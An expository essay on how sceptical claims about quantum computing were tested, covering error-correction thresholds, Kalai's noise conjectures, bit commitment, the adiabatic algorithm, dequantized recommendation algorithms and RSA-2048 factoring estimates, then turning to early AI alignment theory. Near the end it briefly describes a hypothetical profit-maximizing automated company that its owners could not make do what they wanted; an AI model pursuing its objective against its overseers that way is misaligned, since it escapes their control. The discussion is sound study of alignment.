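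Rolf Landauer of IBM suggested that papers on quantum computing carry a warning that the proposal would probably not work. A digital circuit pushes each signal back towards a clean 0 or 1 at every step, and Landauer doubted that anything similar could restore a qubit, whose amplitudes vary continuously. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who worked on such fragile quantum states, called the large quantum computer the experimenter's nightmare. They expected error correction to become exceedingly difficult beyond a few gates.

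Without error correction, current quantum computers are indeed far too unreliable to break RSA-2048. The best-known quantum circuits for doing so use billions of Toffoli gates, so each gate would have to fail less than once in several billion uses. Two-qubit gates on the Helios quantum computer fail about once in 1,270 uses.

Peter Shor and Andrew Steane independently found quantum error-correcting codes in 1995. Such a code measures only whether groups of its physical qubits agree, which reveals errors but not the data. For example, a stray field might rotate one qubit slightly, leaving an amplitude of 0.995 for the correct state and 0.1 for a flipped one. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the check acts on each part separately. The measurement has a 99% chance of finding no error, in which case it returns the qubit to exactly the correct state. Otherwise it finds a complete flip, which the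 computer can undo. The check therefore reduces a continuous error to either no error or a complete flip, providing the restoration that Landauer had thought was missing.

The checks also use faulty gates, so they could add more errors than they remove. The threshold theorem of 1996 shows that they don't if the gates are good enough. For example, suppose that a code survives any single fault and that one protected gate consists of about 140 physical gates. The protected gate fails only if at least two physical gates fail. There are about 10,000 pairs, so if each physical gate fails with probability p, the protected gate fails with probability at most 10,000 × p². With p = 10⁻⁵, this is 10⁻⁶. Protecting the protected gates in the same way gives 10⁻⁸, and a third level gives 10⁻¹². But if p is 10⁻³, the bound after one level is 10⁻², which is worse than no protection. The threshold in this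 example is 10⁻⁴, where the bound equals p. Below it, each level squares the ratio of the bound to the threshold while multiplying the number of gates by only 140, so the number of physical gates needed per protected gate grows slowly with the length of the computation.

The threshold depends on the code and on which qubits can interact. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) reports thresholds of 10⁻⁵ or lower for earlier methods in which qubits interact only with their neighbours. It gives a threshold of about 0.75% for Kitaev's surface code, and some laboratories already had lower error rates. Haroche and Raimond's "nightmare" was now the problem of building many qubits with error rates that experimenters could reach.

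The theorem also assumes that errors at distant places are nearly independent, which is a claim about devices that nobody can derive from quantum mechanics alone.

### Tiny amplitudes and too many parameters

Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory of NP-completeness, objected to how small the amplitudes would be. A quantum computer for factoring would have amplitudes whose first nonzero digit comes hundreds of decimal places after the point, while no physical law has been tested to much more than a dozen places. Levin compared quantum computers to machines that do arithmetic on numbers of any length in one step, and thought theorists should reject both as unrealistic.

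In *Multilinear Formulas and Skepticism of Quantum Computing* (2004), Aaronson replied that tiny numbers also occur in ordinary situations. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and nobody calls that unphysical. If 10,000 photons are each polarized at 45 degrees, each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings has an amplitude of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. No one has to set such an amplitude to thousands of digits, because it results from multiplying moderate ones. Amplitudes also change linearly, as probabilities do, so later steps do not magnify a small error.

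Oded Goldreich, another complexity theorist, argued that the states in Shor's algorithm have an exponentially large "non-degeneracy" and therefore take exponentially long to prepare. He did not define the term and did not think he had to. Without a definition, the only experiment that can test the claim is factoring itself.

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov made a related argument in 2018 that nobody would ever control the 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, continuous amplitudes of a 1,000-qubit state. But an experimenter controls the gates. A circuit of a million gates has a few million settings, and these determine the amplitudes, just as the biases of 1,000 coins determine the probabilities of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes. Dyakonov also objected that the threshold theorem's assumptions never hold exactly in a laboratory. This objection is harder to dismiss, and theorists need to say how nearly the assumptions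 must hold.

Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate in physics, doubted quantum mechanics itself. He thought something like a deterministic cellular automaton underlies it, with parts near the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. He predicted that no quantum computer will factor a large number faster than a classical machine of the same size with parts that small. Stephen Wolfram also expected a deterministic theory to rule out exponential speedups. Any such theory has to explain how players who share entangled particles can win the CHSH game 85% of the time. According to Aaronson, 't Hooft answers that our usual notions of causality and locality may fail in quantum gravity, but Aaronson could not follow this answer.

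't Hooft's prediction compares quantum computers with a hypothetical classical machine of enormous capacity. A cubic metre of it would hold about 10¹⁰⁴ parts of the Planck length, and each could switch about 10⁴³ times a second. Known classical methods would need only a tiny fraction of that capacity to break RSA-2048, so a quantum computer could break it without contradicting the prediction.

### Aaronson's demand for a dividing line

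In a 2004 paper, Aaronson asked the sceptics to be more specific. If quantum mechanics fails somewhere between present experiments and factoring, there should be a set of states that contains every state experimenters have already produced but not the states that factoring needs. Aaronson called such a set a "Sure/Shor separator".

Sceptics can't plausibly separate the quantum states they accept from those they reject by objecting to tiny amplitudes or to entanglement among very many particles. Tiny amplitudes occur even in a state of 10,000 unentangled photons, and an equal superposition of 000…0 and 111…1 entangles very many particles. By 2004 physicists had put molecules of 60 carbon atoms into a superposition of two paths, and had evidence of a current of billions of electrons flowing both ways round a loop at once. Objecting only to tiny amplitudes combined with entanglement doesn't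 help much, because applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit turns the superposition of 000…0 and 111…1 into a superposition of every string with an even number of 1s, which has both properties.

Theories in which superpositions collapse spontaneously do not give sceptics a line between the quantum states already demonstrated and those a quantum computer would need. In the best-known theory, each particle collapses about once in 10¹⁵ seconds, and each collapse affects everything within 10⁻⁷ metres. Aaronson calculated that 10¹⁰ particles within that distance could still compute for about 10⁵ seconds, or more than a day, before a collapse.

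Aaronson proposed a candidate of his own, the tree states, which have short descriptions built from sums and products. The superposition of all even strings is an example. It has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, but up to an overall factor it equals

(0 + 1)(0 + 1)…(0 + 1) + (0 − 1)(0 − 1)…(0 − 1),

because the strings with an odd number of 1s cancel. Aaronson proved that the states of some error-correcting codes have no such short description. The number of operations grows at least like n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial, even for an approximate description. For the states in Shor's algorithm, the paper proves a similar bound only with the help of an unproved conjecture about numbers. Aaronson did not believe that nature is limited to tree states. The point was to show that a vague doubt could become a hypothesis that experimenters might test long before they could factor anything.

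A newer theory, Rational Quantum Mechanics, predicts a limit on the power of quantum computers. It allows only certain rational numbers in the description of a state, so once n is large enough, n qubits hold too little information to specify all the amplitudes. The theory estimates this limit at 200 to 400 qubits for present technologies and never more than 1,000. Beyond it, even perfect qubits would give Shor's algorithm no further exponential advantage. A reader quoted the theory's abstract in July 2026 in a discussion under Aaronson's *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, and Aaronson welcomed the prediction as clearly falsifiable.

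In the same discussion, the philosopher Amit Hagar pointed out that a sceptic doesn't have to reject any part of quantum mechanics. Hagar had argued in 2009 that sceptics should look for problems in the threshold theorem's assumptions about noise. Aaronson answers that, given what physicists know, it would be shocking if scalable quantum computers turned out to be impossible. His view is reasonable, but Hagar is right that experimenters have to check the assumptions.

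### Kalai's two arguments

Gil Kalai has done more than anyone else to turn doubts about noise into mathematics. In *The Quantum Computer Puzzle* (2016), he listed 17 predictions and held that fault tolerance and quantum supremacy are impossible at every scale. He has two separate arguments, one about correlated errors and one about what noisy devices can compute.

The argument about correlated errors began in 2006. Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, illustrates it with three qubits. One gate entangles qubits 1 and 2, another entangles 2 and 3, and a measurement of qubit 2 leaves 1 and 3 entangled although they never interacted. Suppose each gate completely scrambles its two qubits with probability t. In the usual model, the gates fail independently, so the whole process scrambles qubits 1 and 3 together with probability only t², or 1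 in 40,000 if t is 0.005. Kalai conjectures that in any physical process this probability stays close to t, however the qubits are entangled.

Correlated failures would be disastrous for a large entangled state. In a simple model, Kalai assumes that for every pair of qubits, the probability that at least one fails is t, and that the three cases (only the first fails, only the second fails, both fail) are equally likely. In a large system, at least a quarter of the qubits then fail together with probability at least about 2t/9. With t = 0.005, this happens at least about once in 900 rounds. Error-correcting codes rely on such events being exponentially rare.

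Kalai presents this as a conjecture to test, not as a reason to change one's mind about quantum computers. He puts more weight on the argument about computing power, which assumes standard noise and began with a paper he wrote with Guy Kindler on BosonSampling. The output probabilities in BosonSampling are squared permanents. Kalai and Kindler expanded the squared permanent of a random n × n matrix into n levels of terms, with terms at higher levels depending on more entries at once. Each level accounts for an equal share of the variation. If random noise replaces a fraction ε of each entry's variance, the terms at level k shrink by a factor of (1 − ε)ᵏ. With 10% noise, level 5 keeps 59% of its size and level 50 keeps about 0.5%.

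For 100 photons, noise therefore removes most of what makes the probabilities hard to compute. A classical program can approximate the rest from the lowest levels, in polynomial time for any constant noise rate. Aharonov and colleagues' later algorithm for noisy random circuits uses the same effect. Kalai and Kindler also proved that the noisy values become unrelated to the ideal ones once the noise is much larger than 1/n.

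These theorems concern noise that stays constant while the device grows, so a particular chip with low enough noise can still be out of reach of classical computers. To rule that out, Kalai also needs the unproved claim that engineers cannot make the noise low enough. In Quanta Magazine's *The Argument Against Quantum Computers* (2018), he said that the effort required grows exponentially with the number of qubits. In April 2026 he told Yuval Boger, of the quantum computing company QuEra, that attempts to reduce gate errors will "hit a wall" before they reach quantum supremacy. Gate errors have kept falling, however, and Aaronson, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, counts several kinds of hardware whose two-qubit gates succeeded more than 99.9% of the time in 2025.

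Kalai accepts that Google's 2019 sampling experiment refutes the argument if its results stand, but he disputes the results. With several statisticians, he has argued that the data fit Google's noise model poorly. He also suspects that classical calculations about the ideal circuits may have influenced the chip's calibration. In September 2026 he still saw no conclusive evidence that anyone had drawn 500,000 samples from a 20-qubit random circuit of depth 14 with a fidelity above 0.2. Aaronson thinks the larger experiments have been clearly beyond easy classical simulation since about 2024. Kalai's benchmark would be a good way to settle the dispute, because an ordinary computer can calculate all of the roughly one million ideal probabilities for 20 qubits.

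### Error correction on real machines

In the mid-1990s, the two sides disagreed about what engineers could plausibly achieve. The theory of fault tolerance has since made it possible to test the disagreement by experiment. If errors are below the threshold and nearly independent, each increase in the size of a code should reduce the logical error rate by about the same factor. If Kalai is right, the improvement should stop as codes get larger.

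The relevant measure of size is the code distance, d, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the stored information undetected. A surface code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 qubits. Its logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold. Increasing d by 2 should therefore divide the logical error rate by p_th/p, which experimenters call Λ.

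Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reported Λ = 2.14 for distances 3, 5 and 7 on a Willow chip. At distance 7, the logical qubit failed in 0.143% of correction cycles. It lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Many applications need error rates below 10⁻¹⁰. If Λ stayed at 2.14, reaching that rate would take a distance of 51, or about 5,200 physical qubits for each logical one.

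The same experiment found errors that are far from independent. Google's group tested a simpler code, which corrects only one type of error, at distances up to 29. The error rate stopped improving at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle because roughly once an hour a burst of errors hit around 30 neighbouring qubits at once. The group did not know the cause. On earlier chips, similar bursts from high-energy particles came every ten seconds until a change in the circuit design removed most of them. Correlated errors of more ordinary kinds made up an estimated 17% of the total. So the theorem's assumptions hold only approximately on Willow, but well enough for larger codes to work better.

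Other groups have since found the same pattern. In 2025 a Harvard team using neutral atoms reported a factor of about 2.1, and a group in Hefei reported 1.4 on a superconducting chip. Lavasani and colleagues measured a factor of about 12 on Helios in October 2026, using a different code. Hughes (2026) reports in *A new record in quantum error correction* that the resulting failure rate is the lowest yet. If that trend continued, about 430 physical qubits would be enough for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰. For a restricted set of logical two-qubit operations, errors fell by a factor of about 9 between distances 3 and 5, to 7 in 100,000.

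IBM's chips are closer to the threshold. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found that errors fell with distance on selected parts of a processor available over the internet. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) found that a distance-5 code did better than the median distance-3 code in the same area, but that a few poor qubits limited its performance. Computing with logical qubits is also harder than storing them. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports three kinds of logical gate at distance 3. In its simulations, which leave out some correlated errors, all three clearly improve with distance only if physical errors fall by half.

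In April 2026 Kalai told Boger that error-correction results were not yet strong enough to refute either of his arguments. The Helios data came out after that interview and after his September paper, and they seem to count against the conjecture about correlated errors. If t in Kalai's simple model is Helios's two-qubit error rate, 1 in 1,270, then at least 10 of the 37 data qubits would fail together about once in 5,300 cycles. Lavasani and colleagues saw three failures at distance 7 in roughly 600,000 cycles, which should have included more than 100 such events. The code is guaranteed to correct only three errors at a time, so dozens of these events should have caused logical failures. This comparison is rough, because the model treats all pairs alike and complete scrambling may be only a small part of the gate error.

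*The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) proposes to measure energy as well. If noise is correlated in the way Kalai suspects, each improvement in the logical qubits should take more energy than the last. A constant amount of energy per improvement would be evidence against his conjecture.

Kalai has also described a direct test that needs only three qubits. Experimenters would entangle two of them through the third, repeat this with 16 different starting states, and work out how often the process scrambles both entangled qubits together. Measuring a single entangled pair is not enough, because scrambling one qubit of a maximally entangled pair leaves the same state as scrambling both. Existing machines could run the test, but Kalai concedes that few experimenters think it worth their time.

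## Claims and estimates that were overtaken

Experiments are needed to settle Kalai's conjectures about noise, but theorists have overturned many other claims about quantum computers without quantum hardware. They found a hidden assumption in a security proof, showed that one claim was extrapolated from simulations that were too small, found a classical algorithm that matched a quantum speedup, and repeatedly lowered estimates of the resources needed to break RSA.

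### Quantum bit commitment

A bit commitment scheme lets Alice fix a bit now and reveal it to Bob later. *A brief review on the impossibility of quantum bit commitment* (Brassard, Crépeau and colleagues, 1997) compares this to locking a note in a strongbox, handing over the box and later supplying the combination. The scheme must be concealing, so that Bob cannot learn the bit early, and binding, so that Alice cannot change it. Cryptographers wanted to use it as a component of other protocols, such as those for proving identity.

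In 1993 Brassard, Crépeau, Richard Jozsa and Denis Langlois published a quantum protocol with a proof that it was secure even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. Mayers writes in *Unconditionally secure quantum bit commitment is impossible* that other researchers generally accepted the proof for quite some time.

A simpler scheme, which Charles Bennett and Brassard described in 1984, shows what went wrong. To commit to 0, Alice sends Bob a series of photons, each a random 0 or 1. To commit to 1, she does the same but applies a Hadamard gate to each photon before sending it. Bob cannot tell the two cases apart, because any measurement has the same outcome probabilities in both. To open the commitment, Alice announces the bit and the value of each photon, and Bob measures the photons to check. If she sent definite values and lies about the bit, each photon's measured value differs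 from the one she announced with probability 1/2, so with 100 photons she escapes detection with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

But Alice can avoid choosing. She prepares pairs of photons in an equal superposition of 00 and 11, keeps one photon of each pair and sends Bob the other. She can later open a 0 by measuring her photons directly, or a 1 by applying Hadamard gates before measuring. With this state, her results match Bob's in both kinds of measurement.

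Bennett and Brassard pointed out this attack themselves, and the 1993 protocol's designers believed they had blocked it. In October 1995 Dominic Mayers found that the protocol was still vulnerable. Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau independently reached a similar result in March 1996, and soon afterwards Mayers proved that the attack extends to quantum protocols in general.

1. Alice follows the protocol but makes every random choice with a qubit in superposition, and replaces every measurement with gates that record the result in another qubit. She measures only the bits that she has to announce.
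2. When the commitment is complete, Alice and Bob share one of two entangled states, depending on her bit. If Bob's part looks the same in both cases, some operation on Alice's part alone turns one state into the other.

A perfectly concealing scheme is therefore not binding at all. Letting a little information leak does not help much. If Bob can guess the bit correctly with probability 50.5%, Alice can still change it and pass the check with probability at least 98%.

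Several researchers tried to force Alice to make real measurements. Crépeau had her commit to the results with an ordinary scheme that she could not break in the time available. Louis Salvail used two committers too far apart to communicate. Brassard and colleagues explain that neither restriction works because a cheating Alice performs the same steps as an honest one, but in superposition, so she needs no extra computing speed or communication. Adrian Kent nevertheless offered a new protocol and a security proof in *Unconditionally Secure Quantum Bit Commitment*. Brassard and colleagues broke a protocol of Kent's that relied on a temporary limit on computing power.

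The 1993 proof assumed, in effect, that a cheater must at some point make the measurements an honest player would make. Brassard, who co-wrote the proof, was well placed to question this assumption because he had also co-written the 1984 paper that described the entanglement trick.

Quantum key distribution survived because Alice and Bob trust each other and the adversary is an outsider. Commitment is also possible if there are pairs of very different quantum states that no efficient quantum computer can tell apart. Mayers had thought special relativity could not help, but in 1999 Kent showed that it can. His commitment can be secure if Alice and Bob each have agents at two distant sites, who keep exchanging messages too quickly for light to travel between the sites.

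### The adiabatic algorithm and NP-complete problems

Adiabatic computers reach an answer by slowly changing a quantum system that stays in its lowest-energy state, and their inventors hoped they would solve NP-complete problems quickly. *A Quantum Adiabatic Evolution Algorithm Applied to Random Instances* (Farhi et al., 2001) tested the method on Exact Cover, where each clause names three bits and exactly one of them must be 1. In simulations on ordinary computers, using random instances with up to 20 bits, the algorithm's running time grew only as the square of the number of bits.

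Data from small instances cannot distinguish polynomial from exponential growth. For example, n² and 2^(n/5) both grow fourfold as n increases from 10 to 20 bits, but from 20 to 100 bits n² grows 25-fold while 2^(n/5) grows 65,536-fold.

The running time must generally grow as the inverse square of the smallest gap between the two lowest energy levels during the change. If the gap shrinks like 2^(−n/2), the time grows like 2ⁿ.

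Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Umesh Vazirani soon constructed problems with exponentially small gaps. In these problems, the best answer is far from a broad region of good ones. For example, let a string's energy be the number of 1s it contains, but let the energy fall again for strings made up mostly of 1s, reaching its minimum at 11…1. The system first settles near 00…0, because many low-energy strings surround it. Near the end, 11…1 becomes the lowest state. To follow it, the system has to tunnel through an energy barrier to strings that differ in a large share of their bits, and the amplitude for this is exponentially small. If the change is too fast, the system stays near 00…0 and gives the wrong answer.

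The lower bound for black-box search does not apply to the adiabatic algorithm, so the energies had to be analysed directly. The algorithm uses the number of clauses that a string violates, which gives much more information than whether the string is a solution. With 100 variables and three variables per clause, the counts for the 166,751 strings with at most three 1s determine the counts for all 2¹⁰⁰ strings. A polynomial number of queries is enough to learn the whole problem, so only the computation that follows can be hard.

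These were specially built cases, so random ones might still have been easy. In 2008 Peter Young, Sergey Knysh and Vadim Smelyanskiy used a more efficient simulation method to reach 128 bits, and the typical gap still seemed to shrink only polynomially. When they extended the simulations to 256 bits, some instances went through an abrupt transition, which usually means an exponentially small gap, and such instances became more common as size increased. Boris Altshuler, Hari Krovi and Jérémie Roland argued separately that the algorithm fails on random instances of Exact Cover.

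Choi (2010), in *Different Adiabatic Quantum Optimization Algorithms*, pointed out that all these failures concern particular ways of encoding the problem as energies, and that the arguments do not apply to other encodings. A better adiabatic algorithm could still exist, but the quadratic growth reported in 2001 is no longer evidence that one does.

Farhi and colleagues had warned that success on random instances would not show that the algorithm solves an NP-complete problem, because solving one requires it to work on every instance. Aaronson noted in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that the simulations would have been far more convincing if the known classical algorithms had needed exponential time on the same instances.

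The adiabatic algorithm remained useful. Ben Reichardt, building on work by Farhi and colleagues, found satisfiability problems that it solves in polynomial time while simulated annealing takes exponential time. Simulated annealing gets stuck at a narrow barrier that the quantum system can tunnel through. Other classical methods may still solve these problems quickly. D-Wave based its commercial machines on a related process.

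### Linear systems and quantum machine learning

In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations, Ax = b. For N equations, its running time can grow as a power of log N, whereas an ordinary computer needs at least N steps just to write down the solution.

Suppose the matrix A multiplies one pattern of numbers by 1 and another by 1/2, and b contains equal amounts of both. Solving Ax = b means undoing the multiplication, so x contains twice as much of the second pattern as of the first. The quantum computer starts with a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of b. It finds each pattern's multiplier with the Fourier transform from Shor's algorithm, then rotates an extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is 1/2 for the first pattern and 1 for the second. After erasing the multipliers, it measures the extra qubit.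 If the result is 1, which has probability 5/8, the two patterns have amplitudes in the ratio 1 to 2, as in x.

The speedup depends on four conditions.

- The computer can quickly prepare a state with the entries of b as amplitudes.
- Each row of A has few nonzero entries, and the computer can quickly locate them.
- The largest and smallest multipliers do not differ too much. Their ratio is called the condition number, and the running time grows with it.
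- The user needs only a sample or a summary of the solution. Reading out all N entries would take at least about N runs.

Later proposals for quantum machine learning often met the first condition by assuming a memory that loads data into superposition. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash gave an algorithm for recommending products that addressed all the conditions and included a data structure for preparing the states. The algorithm's input is a table of users' ratings. If users have only a few basic types of taste, a low-rank matrix, which is built from a few patterns, approximates the table well. The algorithm samples a product from the user's row of this matrix. Its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

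Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, set out to prove that no classical algorithm could match this. Tang instead found one that is only polynomially slower, described in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). The algorithm uses length-squared sampling, which picks each entry of a table with probability proportional to its square.

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Sum of squares | Chance of picking this row |
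|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 7 | 50 | 50% |

If the program picks Ann's row, it then picks film 1 with probability 36/40, or 90%, and film 2 with probability 10%. Kerenidis and Prakash's data structure stores the sums of squares in a tree, so a program can work down from the total and draw an entry in a few steps, even from an enormous table. A quantum computer uses the same sums to prepare Ann's row as a state with amplitudes 6/√40, 2/√40 and 0. Measuring this state gives each film with the same probability as the classical program does.

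A few sampled rows can represent the whole table if the program divides each by the square root of its probability. The squares of the film 1 ratings add up to 45. One sampled row gives an estimate of 36/0.4 = 90 if it is Ann's, 9/0.1 = 90 if it is Ben's and 0 if it is Cara's. These estimates average 0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 90 = 45, the correct total. The rescaling also gives every row the same length, so no single draw can distort the result too much.

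Tang's program samples rows, then columns from those rows, and computes the main patterns in the resulting small matrix. The size of this matrix depends on the number of patterns and the accuracy required, but not on the number of users or films. The program can then express a user's row of the approximation as a combination of sampled rows. To recommend a film, it draws from those rows and rejects some draws so that the rest have the right probabilities.

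The claimed exponential speedup came from an unequal comparison. The quantum algorithm had a data structure that prepared its input, while the classical algorithms had to read the table. Experts in numerical linear algebra could have noticed this, because Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala had introduced length-squared sampling for low-rank approximation in 1998. In *Quantum-Inspired Algorithms from Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), Chepurko, Clarkson and colleagues showed that the new quantum-inspired algorithms used a standard classical technique "in disguise", and drew on the existing literature to speed them up.

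Researchers soon dequantized other algorithms for low-rank data. The bibliography of *A quantum-inspired algorithm for approximating statistical leverage scores* (2021) includes classical counterparts for support vector machines, regression and low-rank linear systems. *An Improved Classical Singular Value Transformation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) gives a classical recommendation algorithm with the same kind of accuracy guarantee as the quantum one. But *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (2019) found that tables must have a very large dimension before these classical algorithms become preferable to a direct calculation, whose time grows only linearly with the dimension.

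For low-rank data, the quantum advantage is at most polynomial once the quantum and classical algorithms both have the sampling tree. There is stronger evidence for the speedup of the original algorithm for sparse linear systems. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd showed how to turn any quantum circuit into a sparse system with a moderate condition number, so a fast classical method for all such systems would make BPP equal to BQP. Tang's method does not apply to these systems because their matrices are not close to low-rank. For applications that meet the four conditions, the speedup is therefore as secure as the belief that quantum computers are faster than classical ones at all.

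### The cost of factoring a 2048-bit number

Shor's algorithm is still correct, but estimates of how large a quantum computer it needs have fallen sharply. In 2012 the estimate for breaking a 2048-bit RSA key was a billion physical qubits, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. Gidney and Ekerå reduced it to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019). They assumed a flat grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours, one error per 1,000 gates, a microsecond for each round of error correction, and ten microseconds for the control system to react to a measurement. They called their figures "ballpark" and warned of large systemic uncertainties.

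Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, kept all four hardware assumptions and estimated that the task would take less than a week with fewer than a million qubits. Most of the saving came from an approximate form of residue arithmetic, which represents a number by its remainders modulo several primes. To multiply 5 by 9 using the primes 7 and 11, one multiplies the remainders separately. Modulo 7, 9 leaves 2, and 5 × 2 = 10 leaves 3. Modulo 11, 5 × 9 = 45 leaves 1. The only number below 77 with these two remainders is 45.

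A quantum computer can work through about 20,000 small primes one at a time, reusing the same qubits for each. It adds each prime's contribution to a running total and keeps only the 33 leading bits. The answer is approximate but close enough to periodic for Shor's method to work. Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found this approach in 2024. Their version needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion.

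The number of logical qubits fell from about 6,200 to about 1,400. Of these, 1,280 hold the exponent and are idle most of the time, so Gidney stored them in a denser code.

| Part of the machine | Physical qubits |
|---|---|
| 1,280 idle logical qubits, at 430 each | 550,400 |
| 131 active logical qubits, at 1,352 each | 177,112 |
| Workspace and preparation of special states for Toffoli gates | 170,352 |
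| Total | 897,864 |

According to Gidney, people widely assumed before 2024 that arithmetic modulo an n-bit number needs a register of at least n qubits. Alexander May and Lars Schlieper had already shown in 2019 that a single output qubit is enough in principle, but nobody yet knew how to compute that qubit without large intermediate values.

Gidney saw no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. In 2026 several groups reached lower estimates by changing those assumptions. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, replaced the surface code with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, and estimated that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits would be enough. These codes need links between qubits that are not neighbours. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026)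 notes that each qubit would need ten such connections, which do not fit on a flat chip, and that the codes lack efficient decoders and extensive simulations.

Distant qubits are easier to link when they are neutral atoms, because lasers can move the atoms. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, estimated that 11,000 to 14,000 atoms could factor a 2048-bit number, though it would take years. With about 102,000 atoms, the time might fall to 97 days. They assumed a millisecond per round of error correction, which is a thousand times slower than Gidney's figure but several times faster than recent experiments with atoms. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, calculated that splitting an atomic machine into linked modules would add only 16% to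 the running time.

The estimate with the lowest combination of size and running time uses cat qubits, superconducting circuits in which bit flips are rare, so error correction can concentrate on phase errors. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that the algorithm would need 22,593 cat qubits running for 3.14 days. This requires each qubit to go about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If qubits go only about an hour between bit flips, the estimate doubles to 45,000 qubits.

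Multiplying the number of qubits by the running time shows how much of each reduction was a trade of one for the other.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Millions of qubits × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 5.9 |
| Gidney, 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | under 0.1 million | about a month | about 3 |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 0.1 million | 97 days | 9.9 |
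| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 0.02 million | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

The 2025 machine is 22 times smaller than the 2019 one but runs about 15 times longer, so the product of size and running time hardly changed. Only the cat-qubit estimate reduces that product sharply, and it also requires the largest improvement in the qubits themselves.

Researchers were still improving the arithmetic in November 2026. Gidney's circuit does a separate table lookup for each prime, although all the lookups use the same bits of the exponent as the address. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, used one lookup for up to eight primes, which reduced the count to 2.55 billion Toffoli gates on 1,806 logical qubits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a search driven by a language model to redesign the whole calculation.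 Their circuit shares lookups among 22 primes and needs 978 million Toffoli gates on 2,433 logical qubits. The effect on running time depends on the machine. Sharma and Lau found that wide shared lookups help on the surface code but slow down a compact neutral-atom processor.

The 2019 estimate remains valid despite these results, unlike Google's 10,000-year figure, which better simulations showed to be wrong. The estimate describes an explicit construction, so a machine that met its assumptions could still factor the number in about eight hours. But it is not the minimum that an attacker needs.

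An estimate can help people set a deadline even if it is soon overtaken. A draft report from NIST proposed deprecating vulnerable encryption after 2030 and disallowing it after 2035. Gidney endorsed those dates in 2025. He did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he preferred security that does not depend on slow progress. Google has since set 2029 as the target for its own migration. In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, it cites the factoring estimates and advances in hardware and error correction as reasons.

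## Theory about AI systems written before they existed

Early AI safety theorists wanted to know how humans could control AI systems far more capable than any then running, and they had to guess how engineers would build them. They did not agree on what they were studying, whereas everyone who estimated the resources needed for factoring agreed on what a quantum computer is.

### Christiano's case for starting with known techniques

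Much of the earliest work imagined AI as a program that reasons with explicit symbols. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues turned to systems that learn. They named two main obstacles, which were choosing the right objective for a system and making the system behave acceptably when that objective is slightly wrong.

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked with Aaronson on quantum money, proposed a more specific target, "prosaic AGI", meaning a system that matches human abilities but is built from known techniques, with no new insight into how intelligence works. He gave this outcome a chance of more than 10% and expected such a system to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more of a numerical reward. His example of the danger was an automated company that maximizes profit. Its owners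 might benefit while it was weak, but nobody knew how to make a much stronger one do what they wanted.

Christiano argued that theorists could gain only a limited amount by waiting until the design was known. Suppose a theorist's best guess about the design has a 20% chance of being right, and work on a wrong guess is worthless. Someone who waits to learn the true design can then be at most five times as productive per hour as someone who starts now. In general, the gain is at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. Christiano thought the real gain was smaller, because the proposals of the time hardly depended on details such as a network's architecture.

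Some researchers believed that nobody could align future AI systems without a far deeper theory of intelligence. Christiano replied that a claim of impossibility has to rule out every method anyone might think of, and that their arguments fell far short of that standard. Quantum theorists had met that standard for search, but only by counting queries to a black box.

*“Prosaic AI alignment”: 10 years later* (Morgan S, 2026) calls the essay a foundational text whose approach became standard even though people forgot its arguments. The essay's main guess has held up well so far, since today's leading models are neural networks trained by familiar methods on enormous amounts of data. But these models learn first by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning, so theorems about reward-maximizing agents do not automatically apply to them.

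### Debate and PSPACE

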